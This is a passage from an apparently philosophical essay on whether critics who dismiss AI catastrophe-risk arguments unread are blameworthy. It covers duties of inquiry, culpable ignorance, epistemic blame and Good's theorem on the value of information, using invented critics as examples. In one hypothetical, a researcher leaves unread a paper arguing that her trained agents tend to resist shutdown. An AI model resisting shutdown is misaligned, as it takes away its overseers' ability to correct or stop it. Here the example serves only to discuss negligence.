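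She would also have duties about everything else. Feldman and Conee give the example of whether the number of ducks in the world is even. The evidence is perfectly balanced, so suspending judgment is plainly the right response. Hall and Johnson's principle would still give everyone a duty to start counting ducks. They might reply that more important duties usually outweigh this one, but it is hard to see why there should be even a weak duty to count ducks. Any duty to seek evidence must therefore have some limit.

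*Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023), a dissertation from the University of Rochester, proposes that a person has a duty to acquire evidence about a claim only when their present evidence grounds an interest in it. Even then, the duty would cover only evidence that the person has good reason to think they could understand, that is easily accessible, and that has a significant chance of changing their mind. Other duties could outweigh it. The dissertation also keeps Feldman and Conee's account of justification, so Ruth could be irresponsible in not reading the report while her belief remained justified.

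These conditions help distinguish between critics. Ruth can get the report with a click and can probably follow it. Its chance of changing her mind depends on how much she has already heard. Most of the newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimates, which suggests that the chance is significant for someone like her. It is much smaller for the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who could already state the other side's case. Under the proposal, Ruth would therefore have a duty to read the report and the sceptics probably would not, even though their estimates of the risk may be the same.

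Flores and Woodard also defend epistemic norms on gathering evidence. One of their two main arguments is that there is no significant normative difference between responding to the evidence one has and gathering more. Suppose Ruth read the report last year and could recall its main points with a minute's effort. Many people would say that she should make the effort before rejecting the argument. If she could instead look up the same points on her computer in a minute, it seems odd that criticism for not doing so should be merely practical rather than epistemic.

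Their other argument is that we criticise people epistemically for gathering evidence badly. If a man reads only newspapers that agree with him, his friends may call him closed-minded and stop relying on his political opinions, even if those opinions fit what he has read. This criticism seems different from thinking him wicked or imprudent.

Lower trust is not enough to establish a norm, because people also trust a hermit less about current affairs, and the hermit has broken no rule. Yet we criticise the newspaper reader and not the hermit, presumably because the reader could easily have done better. That suggests he broke some norm, but an evidentialist can still reply that the norm is practical and seems epistemic only because of its subject matter. If Flores and Woodard are right, Ruth's inquiry is open to epistemic criticism even if her belief fits the evidence she has.

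### Evidence within easy reach

Simion goes further and criticises the belief itself. She holds that people epistemically ought to form a belief if they have sufficient evidence for it and nothing defeats that evidence. The philosopher Stewart Cohen had argued that such a duty arises only for claims a person attends to, because nobody can attend to everything. Simion answers that people can still have a duty to attend to some things. In her example, Anna, an expert on infectious diseases, tells her colleague George that she has the flu. George ignores her because of a sexist bias and still believes she is healthy. If he had listened and then dismissed what she said out of the same bias, his belief would plainly be unjustified, so it would be strange if ignoring her made it justified.

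Simion limits the duty by how available the evidence is. On her account, a person's evidence consists of the facts they are in a position to know. If there are more of these than the person can take in, only the most easily accessible count. A philosopher so absorbed in writing a paper that she misses what someone says may be rude, but her beliefs remain justified. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion describes her project as the counterpart of Clifford's. He asked whether it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, and she asks whether it is always wrong not to believe when the evidence is sufficient and undefeated.

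Ruth's situation is closer to another of Simion's examples. Margaret believes that human-caused climate change is a hoax because everyone she has talked to says so, and she changes the channel whenever the subject comes on television. In one version, she has spent her whole life in a remote village, where people who have proved reliable on many subjects tell her that scientists and the media lie for money. In the other, she lives in a big city and has plenty of evidence that non-specialists should listen to experts, but can't be bothered to. Simion thinks her belief is justified only in the first version.

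Simion used to explain such cases by a person's social role, such as a citizen's duty to keep up with public affairs. An example from the philosopher Matthew McGrath persuaded her to drop this explanation. In an imaginary society, men are supposed to know the sports results, and a man called Matt doesn't bother to learn them. He violates his social role, but he doesn't seem to go wrong epistemically. Simion now thinks the two Margarets differ in the evidence available to them, since the city-dweller is already in a position to know that she should listen to experts. Her view is now fairly close to Feldman and Conee's on the physicist who notices the objection, because in both cases something the person already has access to undermines the belief.

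Ruth resembles the city-dweller, but the experts she would hear from are much less united. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophe and many barely know the arguments. Simion's account of partial defeat fits Ruth's case better. If one reliable person says that the train leaves at 8 and another says 7, the listener should become less confident about 8, but shouldn't believe 7 instead. Ruth should similarly become less confident that there will be no catastrophe, but that is far from believing there will be one. It is also uncertain whether the contents of a sixty-page report count as easily available, since reading it takes much more effort than leaving the television on.

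Some AI critics have more in common with the villager than with Ruth. For example, a critic may have long heard from well-informed colleagues that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to impress investors. This gives the critic a reason to discount warnings. That reason is much weaker when the warnings come from academics who don't work for the companies, but until the critic learns about those academics, rejecting the warnings could be justified by Simion's standards.

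Evidence that one's own reasoning may be faulty can create a more specific duty to double-check it. Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, imagines Andrea, who works out in her head that her dinner costs $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that is very likely to spoil her arithmetic. The pill hasn't worked, and her sum is right. Palmira argues that she still ought to double-check, and that failing to do so would make it irrational for her to keep her belief.

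The interest of a few specialists is much weaker evidence of error than Andrea's pill. It suggests that Ruth may have missed something, not that she has probably made a mistake. But if she discovered that the articles she relied on had misstated the argument, for instance by claiming that it assumes machines will want to dominate people, Palmira's principle could require her to check before she continued to reject it. She wouldn't have to believe in catastrophe in the meantime, and if she didn't want to spend more time on the question, she could stop rejecting the argument instead.

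### When inquiry and belief pull apart

Friedman (2020) argues in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* that norms of inquiry can conflict with familiar norms of belief. ("Zetetic" comes from a Greek verb for seeking.) She starts from the principle that anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to doing so. Suppose someone wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She has to stand in the street and count, ignoring almost everything else around her so that she doesn't lose her place. Meanwhile, she can see and hear excellent evidence about passers-by, traffic and the weather. Familiar norms of belief at least permit her to form beliefs about all of it, but her inquiry requires her not to.

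Friedman concludes that philosophers should give up the familiar norms and treat all genuine epistemic norms as norms of inquiry. Others think this is an overreaction. Haziza argues in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic* that the two kinds of norm can be reconciled. Falbo argues in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* that norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical, and Flamini says much the same about duties to inquire in *On instrumental zetetic normativity*. The conflict at the Chrysler Building would then be an ordinary clash between a practical norm and an epistemic one, like a clash between a doctor's order to rest and an employer's order to work. McGrath, in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, defends evidentialism by denying that people are always obliged to have the beliefs they would be justified in having. The person counting windows could then ignore the traffic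 without failing in any duty, even if they would be justified in believing many things about it.

If Ruth wants to know whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and reading the report is the only way to find out, then under Friedman's principle she should read it. If there are other good ways, such as a book or a long conversation with a specialist, she may choose among them. If she doesn't want to know, the principle doesn't apply to her. This makes it a poor basis for premise 3, because it exempts the least curious critics, who are the ones proponents complain about most.

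Friedman's view may still give grounds to fault an incurious critic who insists on an answer. As David Thorstad explains in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Friedman counts forming a belief as part of inquiry. Norms of inquiry therefore apply to Ruth's settling the question, and she might have settled it too early. There would then be no sharp line between the shipowner's two faults. A critic who suspends judgment out of boredom would not have settled the question too early.

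### Inquiry as a practical matter

Thorstad distinguishes sharply between belief and inquiry. His view of inquiry in *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) is compatible with the traditional idea that only evidence can justify a belief, but doesn't depend on it. He holds that inquiry is an activity like any other, so an inquiry is rational when it is the best thing for the person to do, all things considered, given the reasons they have and their limited time, memory and attention. He doesn't think inquiry has a separate set of epistemic norms. He points out that people inquire for all sorts of reasons, as when they check the weather before a picnic, and criticise inquiries in practical terms, for instance by calling an investigation of a conspiracy theory a waste of time. He also thinks that separate epistemic norms would explain nothing that practical ones don't.

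By this standard, Ruth's belief may be fine whether or not she reads the report. Whether she should read it depends on what else she could do with the afternoon, how likely it is to teach her something, and how much that would matter. She can also rationally use a shortcut, such as trusting the computer scientists she has read, if it works well enough in her circumstances.

Three philosophers respond to the book in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, and Thorstad replies to each. Alexandra Peláez objects that an inquiry can go well or badly by its own standards. Someone who wastes a week on a conspiracy theory can still investigate it well, by using reliable sources and weighing the counterevidence. Ruth could spend a spare afternoon on the report and investigate it badly, by looking only for silly sentences to quote. Thorstad answers that inquiry may well have internal standards, but it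 doesn't follow that they are epistemic or that they settle what anyone ought to do. Peláez's standards are more useful for judging critics who have read the arguments badly than for deciding whether critics had to read them.

Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's view is too demanding. If people may only pursue the best inquiry open to them, then most of their inquiries, such as those into celebrity gossip, are irrational, because they should be working out how to do the most good instead. Quanbeck would prefer to distinguish several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry could be epistemically rational even if it was a poor use of time overall. Thorstad replies that good options are often easier to find than the best one, and that those who dislike the demands can adopt a less strict version of his view. He doubts that more kinds of rationality would help, because each would come with its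 own demands.

Thorstad also describes arriving in 2020 at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. Some young longtermists there, who gave great moral weight to humanity's distant future, deeply regretted any time not spent inquiring into it. He thinks they overestimated both the risks to humanity and the importance of reducing them. Disagreements like this make his view hard to apply to premise 3. If the best use of Ruth's afternoon depends on how large the risk might be, critics and proponents will often disagree about whether she should read the report because they already disagree about the claims in it. Thorstad has a partial answer, since he judges inquiries by the evidence the person has. On his view, whether Ruth should read the report depends on how large the risk looks to her, including what she can infer from the specialists' interest.

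Jeremy Shipley, the third respondent, argues that only evidence is a reason to believe, but that practical and moral considerations can affect how much evidence is enough. A traveller who must not miss a train needs better evidence about where it stops than one who is merely curious. If a mistake about AI would be very harmful, Ruth may need more than a few articles before she can justifiably reject the argument, in which case her belief is at fault. Thorstad says his own view is compatible with this but notes a well-known alternative, that high stakes affect what people should be prepared to act on but not how much evidence they need for belief.

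### Reasons that recommend without obliging

Most of these philosophers assume that an epistemic reason to inquire would have to create a duty. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, denies this, because some reasons only recommend an action. For example, someone can have a good reason to give a stranger an expensive present without being obliged to. People deserve praise for acting on such a reason but no blame for failing to.

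In Yarandi's example, Jane has spent two months in a library and concluded that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. She then learns that forgers have replaced some historical documents in one of the city's 800 libraries. If each library is equally likely to be affected, the chance that hers is affected is about 0.1%, which is far too low for her to give up the belief. But it still gives her a good reason to ring the library. Yarandi argues that this reason is epistemic because ringing makes Jane a more trustworthy source. Yet if she says that she has lost interest in Catherine the Great and doesn't ring, she has done nothing epistemically wrong. In the example, she does ring, and learns that forgeries had replaced over 90% of the documents before she began her research, so she has to give up the belief.

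If the report is like the first piece of news about the forgery, Ruth can't be criticized on epistemic grounds for either her belief or her inquiry. Reading the report would be to her credit, but premise 3, taken as a claim about epistemic duty, would be false of her. This answer is attractive for a private person with a small doubt, and it fits how people usually talk about reading widely, which they admire but don't demand.

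The answer is less convincing for someone who keeps repeating the claim. Jane can say she no longer cares about Catherine the Great, but if she keeps lecturing about the empress's baths, her listeners will reasonably trust her less for not having picked up the phone. Yarandi allows that Jane's job as a researcher might require more of her, though this would be a non-epistemic requirement. The strength of the doubt also matters. Ruth has no figure like one in 800, and specialists she trusts seem to think the report may well contain something important. The stronger her reason to believe them, the less easily she can keep rejecting the argument while treating the reading as optional.

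## When ignorance is blameworthy

Even if Ruth has a duty to open the report, she might not be to blame for leaving it closed. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, explains the difference with a kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar. She acts wrongly, but our indignation tends to fade when we learn that she has a disorder that weakens her self-control. The disorder doesn't make the theft right, but it is an excuse, which makes blame inappropriate, as Brink and Nelkin (2024) note. People can also break norms of belief without being to blame, and Brown (2017), in *Blame and wrongdoing*, looks for an account of such blameless violations that covers both action and belief.

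Premise 3 of the charge of culpable dismissal states a duty, and premise 4 states that the critic has no excuse. The most obvious excuse is ignorance. A critic who hasn't read the AI risk argument doesn't know its premises, and may not know of any reason to read it. So whether premise 4 is true depends largely on when ignorance is an excuse.

### Benighting acts

Ignorance usually excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. Suppose a doctor throws away a medical journal unread because she would rather watch television. A month later she gives a patient a treatment that an article in the journal had shown to be dangerous, and he goes blind. She was doing her best with what she knew when she treated him, so her fault seems to lie in having thrown the journal away. In *Culpable Ignorance*, Smith (1983) calls such an act a "benighting act" because it leaves the person in the dark about something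 they later need to know.

A doctor can also miss the article innocently. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick, 2008) mentions a doctor whose nurse accidentally threw out the journal supplement that described a side effect. The doctor ought to have known about the side effect, but she isn't to blame for not knowing.

For a critic, the benighting act might be deleting an accurate summary of the AI risk argument, and the later act might be telling the public that no such argument exists. Smith asks whether people in this position are to blame for the later act as well as the earlier one. Conservatives think that culpable ignorance is no excuse for the later act, Liberals think it is a full excuse, and Moderates think it is a partial one. (The labels have nothing to do with politics.)

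The argument for the Liberal view is that the careless doctor, while treating the patient, has the same beliefs and good intentions as the doctor with the clumsy nurse. If one of them is blameless for the treatment, it is hard to see why the other isn't. The careless doctor did bring her ignorance on herself, but she is already to blame for that. Smith concluded in 1983 that Conservatives and Moderates could defend extra blame only by appealing to moral luck, the idea that people can deserve more blame because of things they don't control. For example, two doctors might throw away the same journal, but only one might ever meet a patient whom the article would have saved. Smith now thinks that even moral luck doesn't fully support extra blame, and that no other argument does either. *In Defense of Moderation* disagrees, and tries to show that a person can deserve some blame for the later act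 even if blame depends on the quality of their will, which is roughly how much they care about others.

On the Liberal view, a critic is to blame for deleting the summary but not for what he later tells the public. This seems too lenient toward a columnist who writes twenty articles on the subject. However, a Liberal can point out that the columnist passed up a chance to look at the argument before each article. He has then committed twenty benighting acts, so he deserves more blame than someone who deletes the summary and never mentions AI again.

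Some ignorance doesn't result from a benighting act. *Negligence and Culpable Ignorance* (2009), a blog post, distinguishes earlier negligence from a failure to appreciate evidence that a person already has, and argues that people deserve some blame for what they do because of that failure to appreciate evidence. This criticism would apply to Ruth if the specialists' interest in the report should have made her less confident but didn't.

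### The regress argument

Some philosophers think we can hardly ever justify blaming people for what they do in ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Michael Zimmerman originated the argument for this view in 1997 and Gideon Rosen published a version in 2004. Suppose, for example, that Paul, a radio presenter, tells his listeners that nobody has a serious argument for AI catastrophe. Assume that this is false and that he wrongs them by misleading them.

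1. Paul doesn't know that he is misleading anyone, so he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. People can't choose their beliefs at will. So he is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from something he did or failed to do, such as deleting a summary that a listener sent him.
3. Deleting the summary was an act like any other. Unless he knew at the time that he ought to read it, he is to blame for deleting it only if he is to blame for not knowing that.
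4. That further ignorance must come from a still earlier act or omission, and the same question arises about it.
5. So Paul is to blame only if, at some point, he knew that he ought to find out more and chose not to.

Zimmerman thinks that what people do in ignorance very rarely stems from akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. Rosen adds that we can't tell in any particular case whether it does, because we know too little about other people's minds, or even our own. Either way, most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unwarranted.

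Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, applies the argument to moral ignorance too. If Paul knew that a serious argument existed, but sincerely thought that presenters owe their listeners only entertainment, he would still have an excuse unless that belief was his own fault. Rosen supports this seemingly lenient conclusion with a good example. A Sumerian lord in the biblical period buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. He does something terrible, but it would have taken a moral genius to see that it was wrong, and it seems unfair to blame him for not being one. Rosen allows that the case would be different if the argument against slavery had been obvious.

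If the regress argument is sound, premise 4 is false of almost everyone, because few people who dismiss AI risk arguments think at the time that they ought to read them first. Confident critics would be the safest from blame, since they are the least likely to think this. But a critic who relies on this defence also has to stop blaming proponents for frightening people, because few proponents believe they are doing anything wrong.

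### Whether the critic could have known better

One could resist the argument by denying that knowing failures are so rare. FitzPatrick admits to eating large bowls of ice cream while fully aware that, given his cholesterol, he shouldn't. He thinks that guilt felt at the time is often good evidence of akrasia, because people who believe they are acting well have nothing to feel guilty about. Such failures may be especially common in inquiry, where it is easy to put things off. Someone who feels guilty about putting off the same article for the fifth time probably knows that they ought to read it.

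Others accept that blame requires awareness but deny that the awareness must be conscious. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan's libertarian friends tell her that she needn't pay taxes. She finds their arguments unconvincing but wants to fit in, so she persuades herself and doesn't pay. Deep down she still believes that she should, and this seems enough to make her blameworthy. A young researcher in a laboratory where everyone jokes about killer robots could similarly persuade herself that she needn't engage with AI risk arguments, while still believing deep down that she should.

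FitzPatrick's main reply is that ignorance can be culpable even if the person was never aware of doing wrong. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. Potter has lived for years in the same town as people who disagree with him, but he dismisses their views as "socialist" without reflection. He never thinks he is doing wrong, and perhaps never has. FitzPatrick still considers his ignorance culpable, because nothing in his abilities or surroundings made it unreasonably hard for him to learn better, and he failed to do so out of vices such as arrogance, laziness, dismissiveness and incuriosity. People could therefore reasonably expect more of him, and FitzPatrick thinks culpable ignorance requires this rather than akrasia.

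Neil Levy objects that it isn't reasonable to expect Potter to do better, because the challenges he meets seem irrelevant to him. He doesn't regard his arrogance as a vice, so he sees no reason to correct it. But FitzPatrick's description of Potter partly answers this objection. As a businessman, Potter knows not to rely on a single firm with a vested interest for market analysis, but he doesn't apply this standard to his moral views. Many critics of AI risk arguments have similar knowledge. A historian who would fail a student for reviewing a book from its jacket can't plead ignorance of the standard if she judges the AI risk argument by the plot of a film.

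It is harder to say when a critic is being dismissive. Someone who ignores forty alarming claims a year, and is right to ignore thirty-nine of them, may be arrogant or may be sensibly saving time. Calling the habit a vice doesn't settle which, because we first have to know how much attention the claims deserved. FitzPatrick admits that there is no clear general test for what people can reasonably be expected to know. He also thinks we should withhold blame where the background facts are so difficult that reflective people disagree about them. The risk from AI is plausibly that difficult, which is a good excuse for getting the answer wrong but a much weaker one for never having looked at the arguments.

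James Montmarquet disputes step 2 instead. He argues that people can directly control how carefully they form beliefs, just as they can control how carefully they whistle, so they can be directly to blame for careless beliefs. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, whereas a belief is a state that results from actions. Even if Zimmerman is right about beliefs, a critic controls whether to open a document, so much of the charge doesn't depend on Montmarquet's theory.

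A more radical reply is that people can be to blame for things they were unaware of. George Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A row at the school keeps her for several hours, and she forgets the dog. When she returns, it is unconscious. She seems to be to blame, even though she bears the dog no ill will, couldn't have predicted the row, and made no earlier choice that looks wrong. Sher and others explain this by saying that she should have remembered the dog, because she had the capacity to do so and nothing serious prevented her from using it.

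Levy doubts this too. People don't decide to remember things, so whether someone exercises a capacity to remember on a given afternoon may be partly chance. It is also unclear how to tell whether Alessandra had the capacity. If she would forget the dog during almost any row of that kind, it seems wrong to say she could have remembered it.

Even if unexercised capacities can justify blame, they give the proponents' charge only limited support. Sher and his allies ask what people should be aware of, given the evidence and abilities they already have, and distinguish this from any duty to gather more evidence. Their approach could explain why Ruth is at fault for not noticing that the specialists' interest undermines her confidence, but it doesn't show that she had to read the report. Many of them also think that people must be aware of something only because they need that awareness to meet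 their moral obligations. The approach therefore applies more easily to someone who approves AI systems for release than to someone with a private opinion about them.

### Negligence, recklessness and wilful ignorance

People can be in very different states of mind when they leave the same document unread. Suppose a researcher named Lena trains AI agents at a company. A colleague sends her a ten-page paper arguing that agents trained by her method will tend to resist being shut down. She doesn't read it, and she approves the release of a new agent.

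Lena files the paper with the newsletters, and it never occurs to her that it might matter. She is negligent if a reasonably careful researcher in her job would have considered that possibility.

She is reckless if she is aware of the risk and takes it without good reason. For example, she might read the title, think there is a one in twenty chance that the paper describes a real problem, and approve the release anyway to meet a Friday deadline.

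She is wilfully ignorant if she leaves the paper unread to avoid knowing whether it is right. For example, she may suspect that it is right and realise that she would have to delay the release if she read it. Thomas Aquinas called this "affected ignorance", in which a person chooses not to know in order to have an excuse.

The regress argument does little to excuse the wilfully ignorant Lena. FitzPatrick thinks Rosen would agree that people are blameworthy in such cases, because a person who deliberately keeps herself ignorant usually knows she is failing in a duty to find out.

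Recklessness is more disputed. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, argues that people who act from ignorance can be to blame even if they are not to blame for the ignorance itself. Someone who is unsure whether an act is seriously wrong can be at fault for doing it anyway. The reckless Lena may not be to blame for being unsure about shutdown, but she could have waited until Monday. A defender of the regress argument would ask whether she thought the deadline justified the risk. Björnsson, in *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, describes a museum visitor, Vera, who knows there might be a vase outside the door but thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it. Under the regress argument, Vera has an excuse unless she once knowingly risked reaching a mistaken moral view. Most people would say her self-serving view of what she is entitled to makes her look worse, and the same seems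 true of Lena.

Negligence is the hardest of these to defend as a ground for blame, because the negligent Lena isn't aware of any risk. Trofimov (2022) discusses lawyers and philosophers who reject criminal liability for negligence for roughly this reason. They accept that a court may make a negligent person pay for the damage, as long as the aim is to share costs efficiently.

Even if people can be blameworthy for negligence, the standard of care has to be realistic. Rosen imagines Ed, who strays onto private land while walking through the woods. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly misses clear signs, but not if he looks out for signs and somehow misses them. He could have checked the property records at the municipal office before setting out, but only a person of "maximal prudence" would do that, and morality requires only ordinary prudence. Lena's colleague has in effect put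 up a sign, whereas a researcher who has never heard of any problem with her method doesn't have to search the whole AI safety literature in case there is one.

These cases are very hard to tell apart from outside, because in all of them Lena hasn't read the paper and the release has been approved. Even Lena may not be able to tell from memory, as Bengio's case suggests. Proponents who accuse AI researchers of wilful ignorance need evidence about motives, such as a message asking colleagues not to put concerns about AI risk in writing. A financial interest in the answer isn't enough, because someone who has one may merely be careless.

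### Blame for beliefs that wrong nobody

Lena may endanger other people, so she is open to moral blame. Ruth keeps her opinion to herself, so it is hard to find anyone she has wronged, and any blame she deserves would have to be purely epistemic.

People do seem to blame one another in this way. Cardiff University's *Can People Be Epistemically Blameworthy?* gives the example of an uncle who finds parts of the QAnon conspiracy theory interesting. His relatives blame him for taking the theory seriously on so little evidence, even though they aren't worried that he will shoot anyone. But blame normally has a sting that a low opinion of someone's reasoning lacks. A theory of epistemic blame has to explain where that sting comes from when nobody has been wronged.

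Brown (2018), in *What is epistemic blame?*, adapts Sher's account of moral blame. Roughly, the niece blames her uncle when she believes that he has formed a belief badly, wishes that he hadn't, and is therefore inclined to react, for instance by getting annoyed or telling him off. This describes many family arguments well, but it may count too much as blame. A chess coach can wish that a beginner hadn't misjudged a position, and be inclined to point it out, without blaming the beginner.

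Cameron Boult (2024) explains in *Blame and our relations as knowers* that people expect one another to be trustworthy sources of information, and that they rely on this to coordinate and learn. A person who forms beliefs badly can damage this relationship with others. On Boult's account, to blame that person epistemically is to adjust the relationship in response, for example by no longer taking their word on the subject or by not wanting to work through a question with them. A niece might stop trusting her uncle about politics but still trust him about car repairs.

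However, people also withdraw trust from those who have an excuse. If a critic repeats a false summary that a reliable friend gave him, his listeners should stop relying on him about AI whether or not he is at fault. *Epistemic Blame Isn't Relationship Modification* argues that Boult's account therefore leaves no distinction between blameworthy people and excused ones. In *Epistemic blame as relationship modification*, Boult (2023) responds to a similar objection by saying that the objector has misunderstood the role of judgments that a relationship is damaged. On this reading, lowering trust in someone counts as blame only when it responds to a judgment that they have failed to meet the relationship's expectations, and someone misled by a reliable friend arguably hasn't failed in this way. That seems a fair answer, but we would need to know what people can reasonably expect of one another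 before we could use the account to decide who is to blame.

Matheson and Milam argue in *The Case against Non-Moral Blame* that non-moral blame is never justified. They begin with Roberto Baggio, whom fans around the world blamed for sending the last Italian penalty over the bar in the 1994 World Cup final. On their view, Baggio's fans could call it a dreadful penalty, and Ruth's friends could call her opinion badly supported, but neither group would be entitled to blame anyone. *Epistemically blameworthy belief* argues, by contrast, that some people are blameworthy for a belief even though they aren't plausibly to blame morally or socially.

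Baggio was trying to score, so he is an imperfect comparison for a critic who refuses to read an argument. The critic is more like a player who skips training, and it seems more reasonable to blame that player. However, we may blame him because he lets down his teammates, in which case the blame is moral after all.

This disagreement matters most when the charge of culpable dismissal is made against private critics. In *Standing to epistemically blame*, Boult accepts that people are entitled to blame others only for what is in some sense their own business, and argues that an epistemic failing becomes someone's business by damaging a relationship with them. Ruth's opinion is perhaps her friend's business, but hardly anyone else's. Everyone who relies on a newspaper column, however, can blame the columnist for carelessness even if Matheson and Milam are right, because that carelessness is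 their business and probably wrongs them too.

### Conditions for blaming a non-reader

A critic who rejects the AI risk argument without reading it seems to be blameworthy when all of these conditions hold:

1. The critic can get hold of an accurate statement of the main arguments and understand it.
2. There is a warning sign, meaning something the critic has noticed, or would notice with ordinary care, that suggests the arguments may be better than they seem.
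3. The cost of reading is bearable, given the critic's other commitments.
4. Somebody can fairly expect the critic to read before rejecting, for instance because they rely on the critic's opinion.
5. The critic has no excuse, such as illness or a misleading summary from a source they had every reason to trust.

The regress argument requires a knowing failure, whereas these conditions require a warning sign. A critic needn't have thought "I ought to read this", but must have had some reason, by their own standards, to think again. This sets a higher bar for blame than asking whether people could have found something out, and it largely answers Levy's objection, though a strict defender of the regress argument would still reject it. People will argue most about the fair expectation condition. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, for example, ties such expectations to people's social roles. Most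 of the conditions come in degrees, so some critics will be only slightly to blame.

Rosa is the first of three imaginary critics. She works nights as a hospital porter and looks after two children. A colleague asks her whether AI will kill everyone, and Rosa, who has seen a trailer for a film about it, says that it's rubbish. She could find a summary online, but she has seen no sign that there is more to the idea than the film, she has little free time, and nobody will act on her answer. Her belief has little support, and "I don't know" would have been a better reply, but it would be ridiculous to blame her for it.

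Martin writes for a national newspaper and has published four columns describing fear of AI as a cult with no arguments. A computer scientist whom he has often quoted with approval sends him an accurate two-page summary, with a note saying that his columns attack a position nobody holds. He deletes both and writes a fifth column. He could read and understand the summary in ten minutes, the warning came from someone he trusts, and his readers assume he knows what he is writing about. He may sincerely believe he is right, but he wouldn't review a novel he hadn't read, so he knows the relevant standard and has failed to apply it, much as Potter did. He would be to blame either way, for negligence if the note made no impression on him, or for recklessness if he wondered whether it was true and went ahead anyway.

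Inés, who studies image compression, gives her students a lecture on the future of AI. For the section on catastrophe, she relies on an article by an eminent colleague whose work on other subjects has always been reliable. The article wrongly states that proponents of the AI risk argument assume intelligent machines will want to dominate people, and Inés tells her students that this is silly. She could easily have read the argument itself, and her students can fairly expect her to describe it correctly, but she had no reason to doubt the article. Although she has misled them, she is no more to blame than the doctor whose nurse threw away the supplement.

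After the lecture, a student tells Inés that the article misstated the argument. Now that she has been warned, she won't have the same excuse if she repeats the article's version next year without checking it. She can spend an hour checking whether the student is right, or she can leave that section out.

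## What limited attention permits

Whether a critic is to blame for not reading depends partly on whether they could reasonably have spared the time. Limited attention is a weak defense if it only means "I was busy", since most people can find ten minutes. The strongest version of the argument is that the critic needs no excuse, because time spent on one alarming claim is taken from everything else, including other alarming claims. Someone who gave ten hours each to forty such claims a year would spend ten working weeks on them, mostly on nonsense. Ignoring most of them is a better policy on average, and it seems unfair to blame people for following the best policy available to them, even in the rare case where they ignore a claim that turns out to be right.

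Economists call this policy rational inattention, which means leaving available information unprocessed because processing it would take more effort than it is worth. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the theory by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), begins with the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

### Good's theorem

There is almost always a case for looking at evidence when doing so takes no time, effort or money. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces similar arguments back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of Hosiasson's examples,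 a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, when he can take pictures only if the weather is fine. If he can hear a forecast for free, he can go when it is good and stay at home when it is bad. If no forecast would change his plans, he loses nothing by listening.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government that wants to maximise total income can impose one tax system on the whole country or pick the best system for each state. Picking separately can't do worse, because in every state the system it picks is at least as good as the national one. In Good's proof, the possible results of looking take the place of the states, and the available acts take the place of the tax systems:

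Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. The left side is the value of looking first and then doing whatever is best given the result, and the right side is the value of choosing an act now. They are equal only if one act is best whatever the result.

Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking at something must not change it, as happens when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights a match to make sure it is dry. The person must also be certain of learning sensibly from the result and acting on it, so the theorem guarantees nothing for people who expect what they read to fool them. However, the result needn't be conclusive. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended the theorem to evidence that only makes people more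 or less confident, which is the usual effect of reading an argument.

Ahmed and Salow think a free look can sometimes do harm. Imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. You can see where the hand points only to within one position. For 60 cents you can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the position is an odd number, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before you look, the chances are equal, so neither ticket is worth the price. If you look when the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you buy the even ticket and lose. You lose in a similar way wherever the hand points. The example relies on the disputed assumption that you can't tell exactly what your evidence is and work back from it to the true position.

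*Can free evidence be bad?* describes an exception that is more relevant to AI risk. On plausible theories of how to decide with imprecise probabilities, Good's theorem doesn't hold for people who can say only that the chance of catastrophe is, for example, between 1% and 20%. Many people are probably in this position. But losing the theorem's guarantee doesn't mean that they would do better to ignore the evidence.

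For most critics, the important condition is that looking requires giving up nothing. Ahmed and Salow exclude any loss of money, time or opportunity, including the time it would take to read everything on a subject before writing about it. Good himself, as Torsell quotes him, defended looking only "provided that the cost is negligible". His theorem therefore counts against a critic who refuses to listen while a colleague explains the argument over lunch, but it doesn't oblige anyone to read a book. It also applies only to information that could change what a person does. Rosa, the hospital porter, would do nothing differently whatever she learned about AI, so the information has no practical value to her. At least one of a columnist's decisions, what to print, does depend on it.

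### What ten hours of reading is worth

Suppose Omar, an accountant, hears the AI risk argument at a party and gives its conclusion a 1% chance of being true. If it is true, he could spend 20 hours helping a campaign for safety rules, and he would value the result as much as 1,000 hours of his own time. If it is false, the 20 hours are wasted. (The figures are invented. Measuring everything in hours makes it easy to compare the benefits with the cost of reading.)

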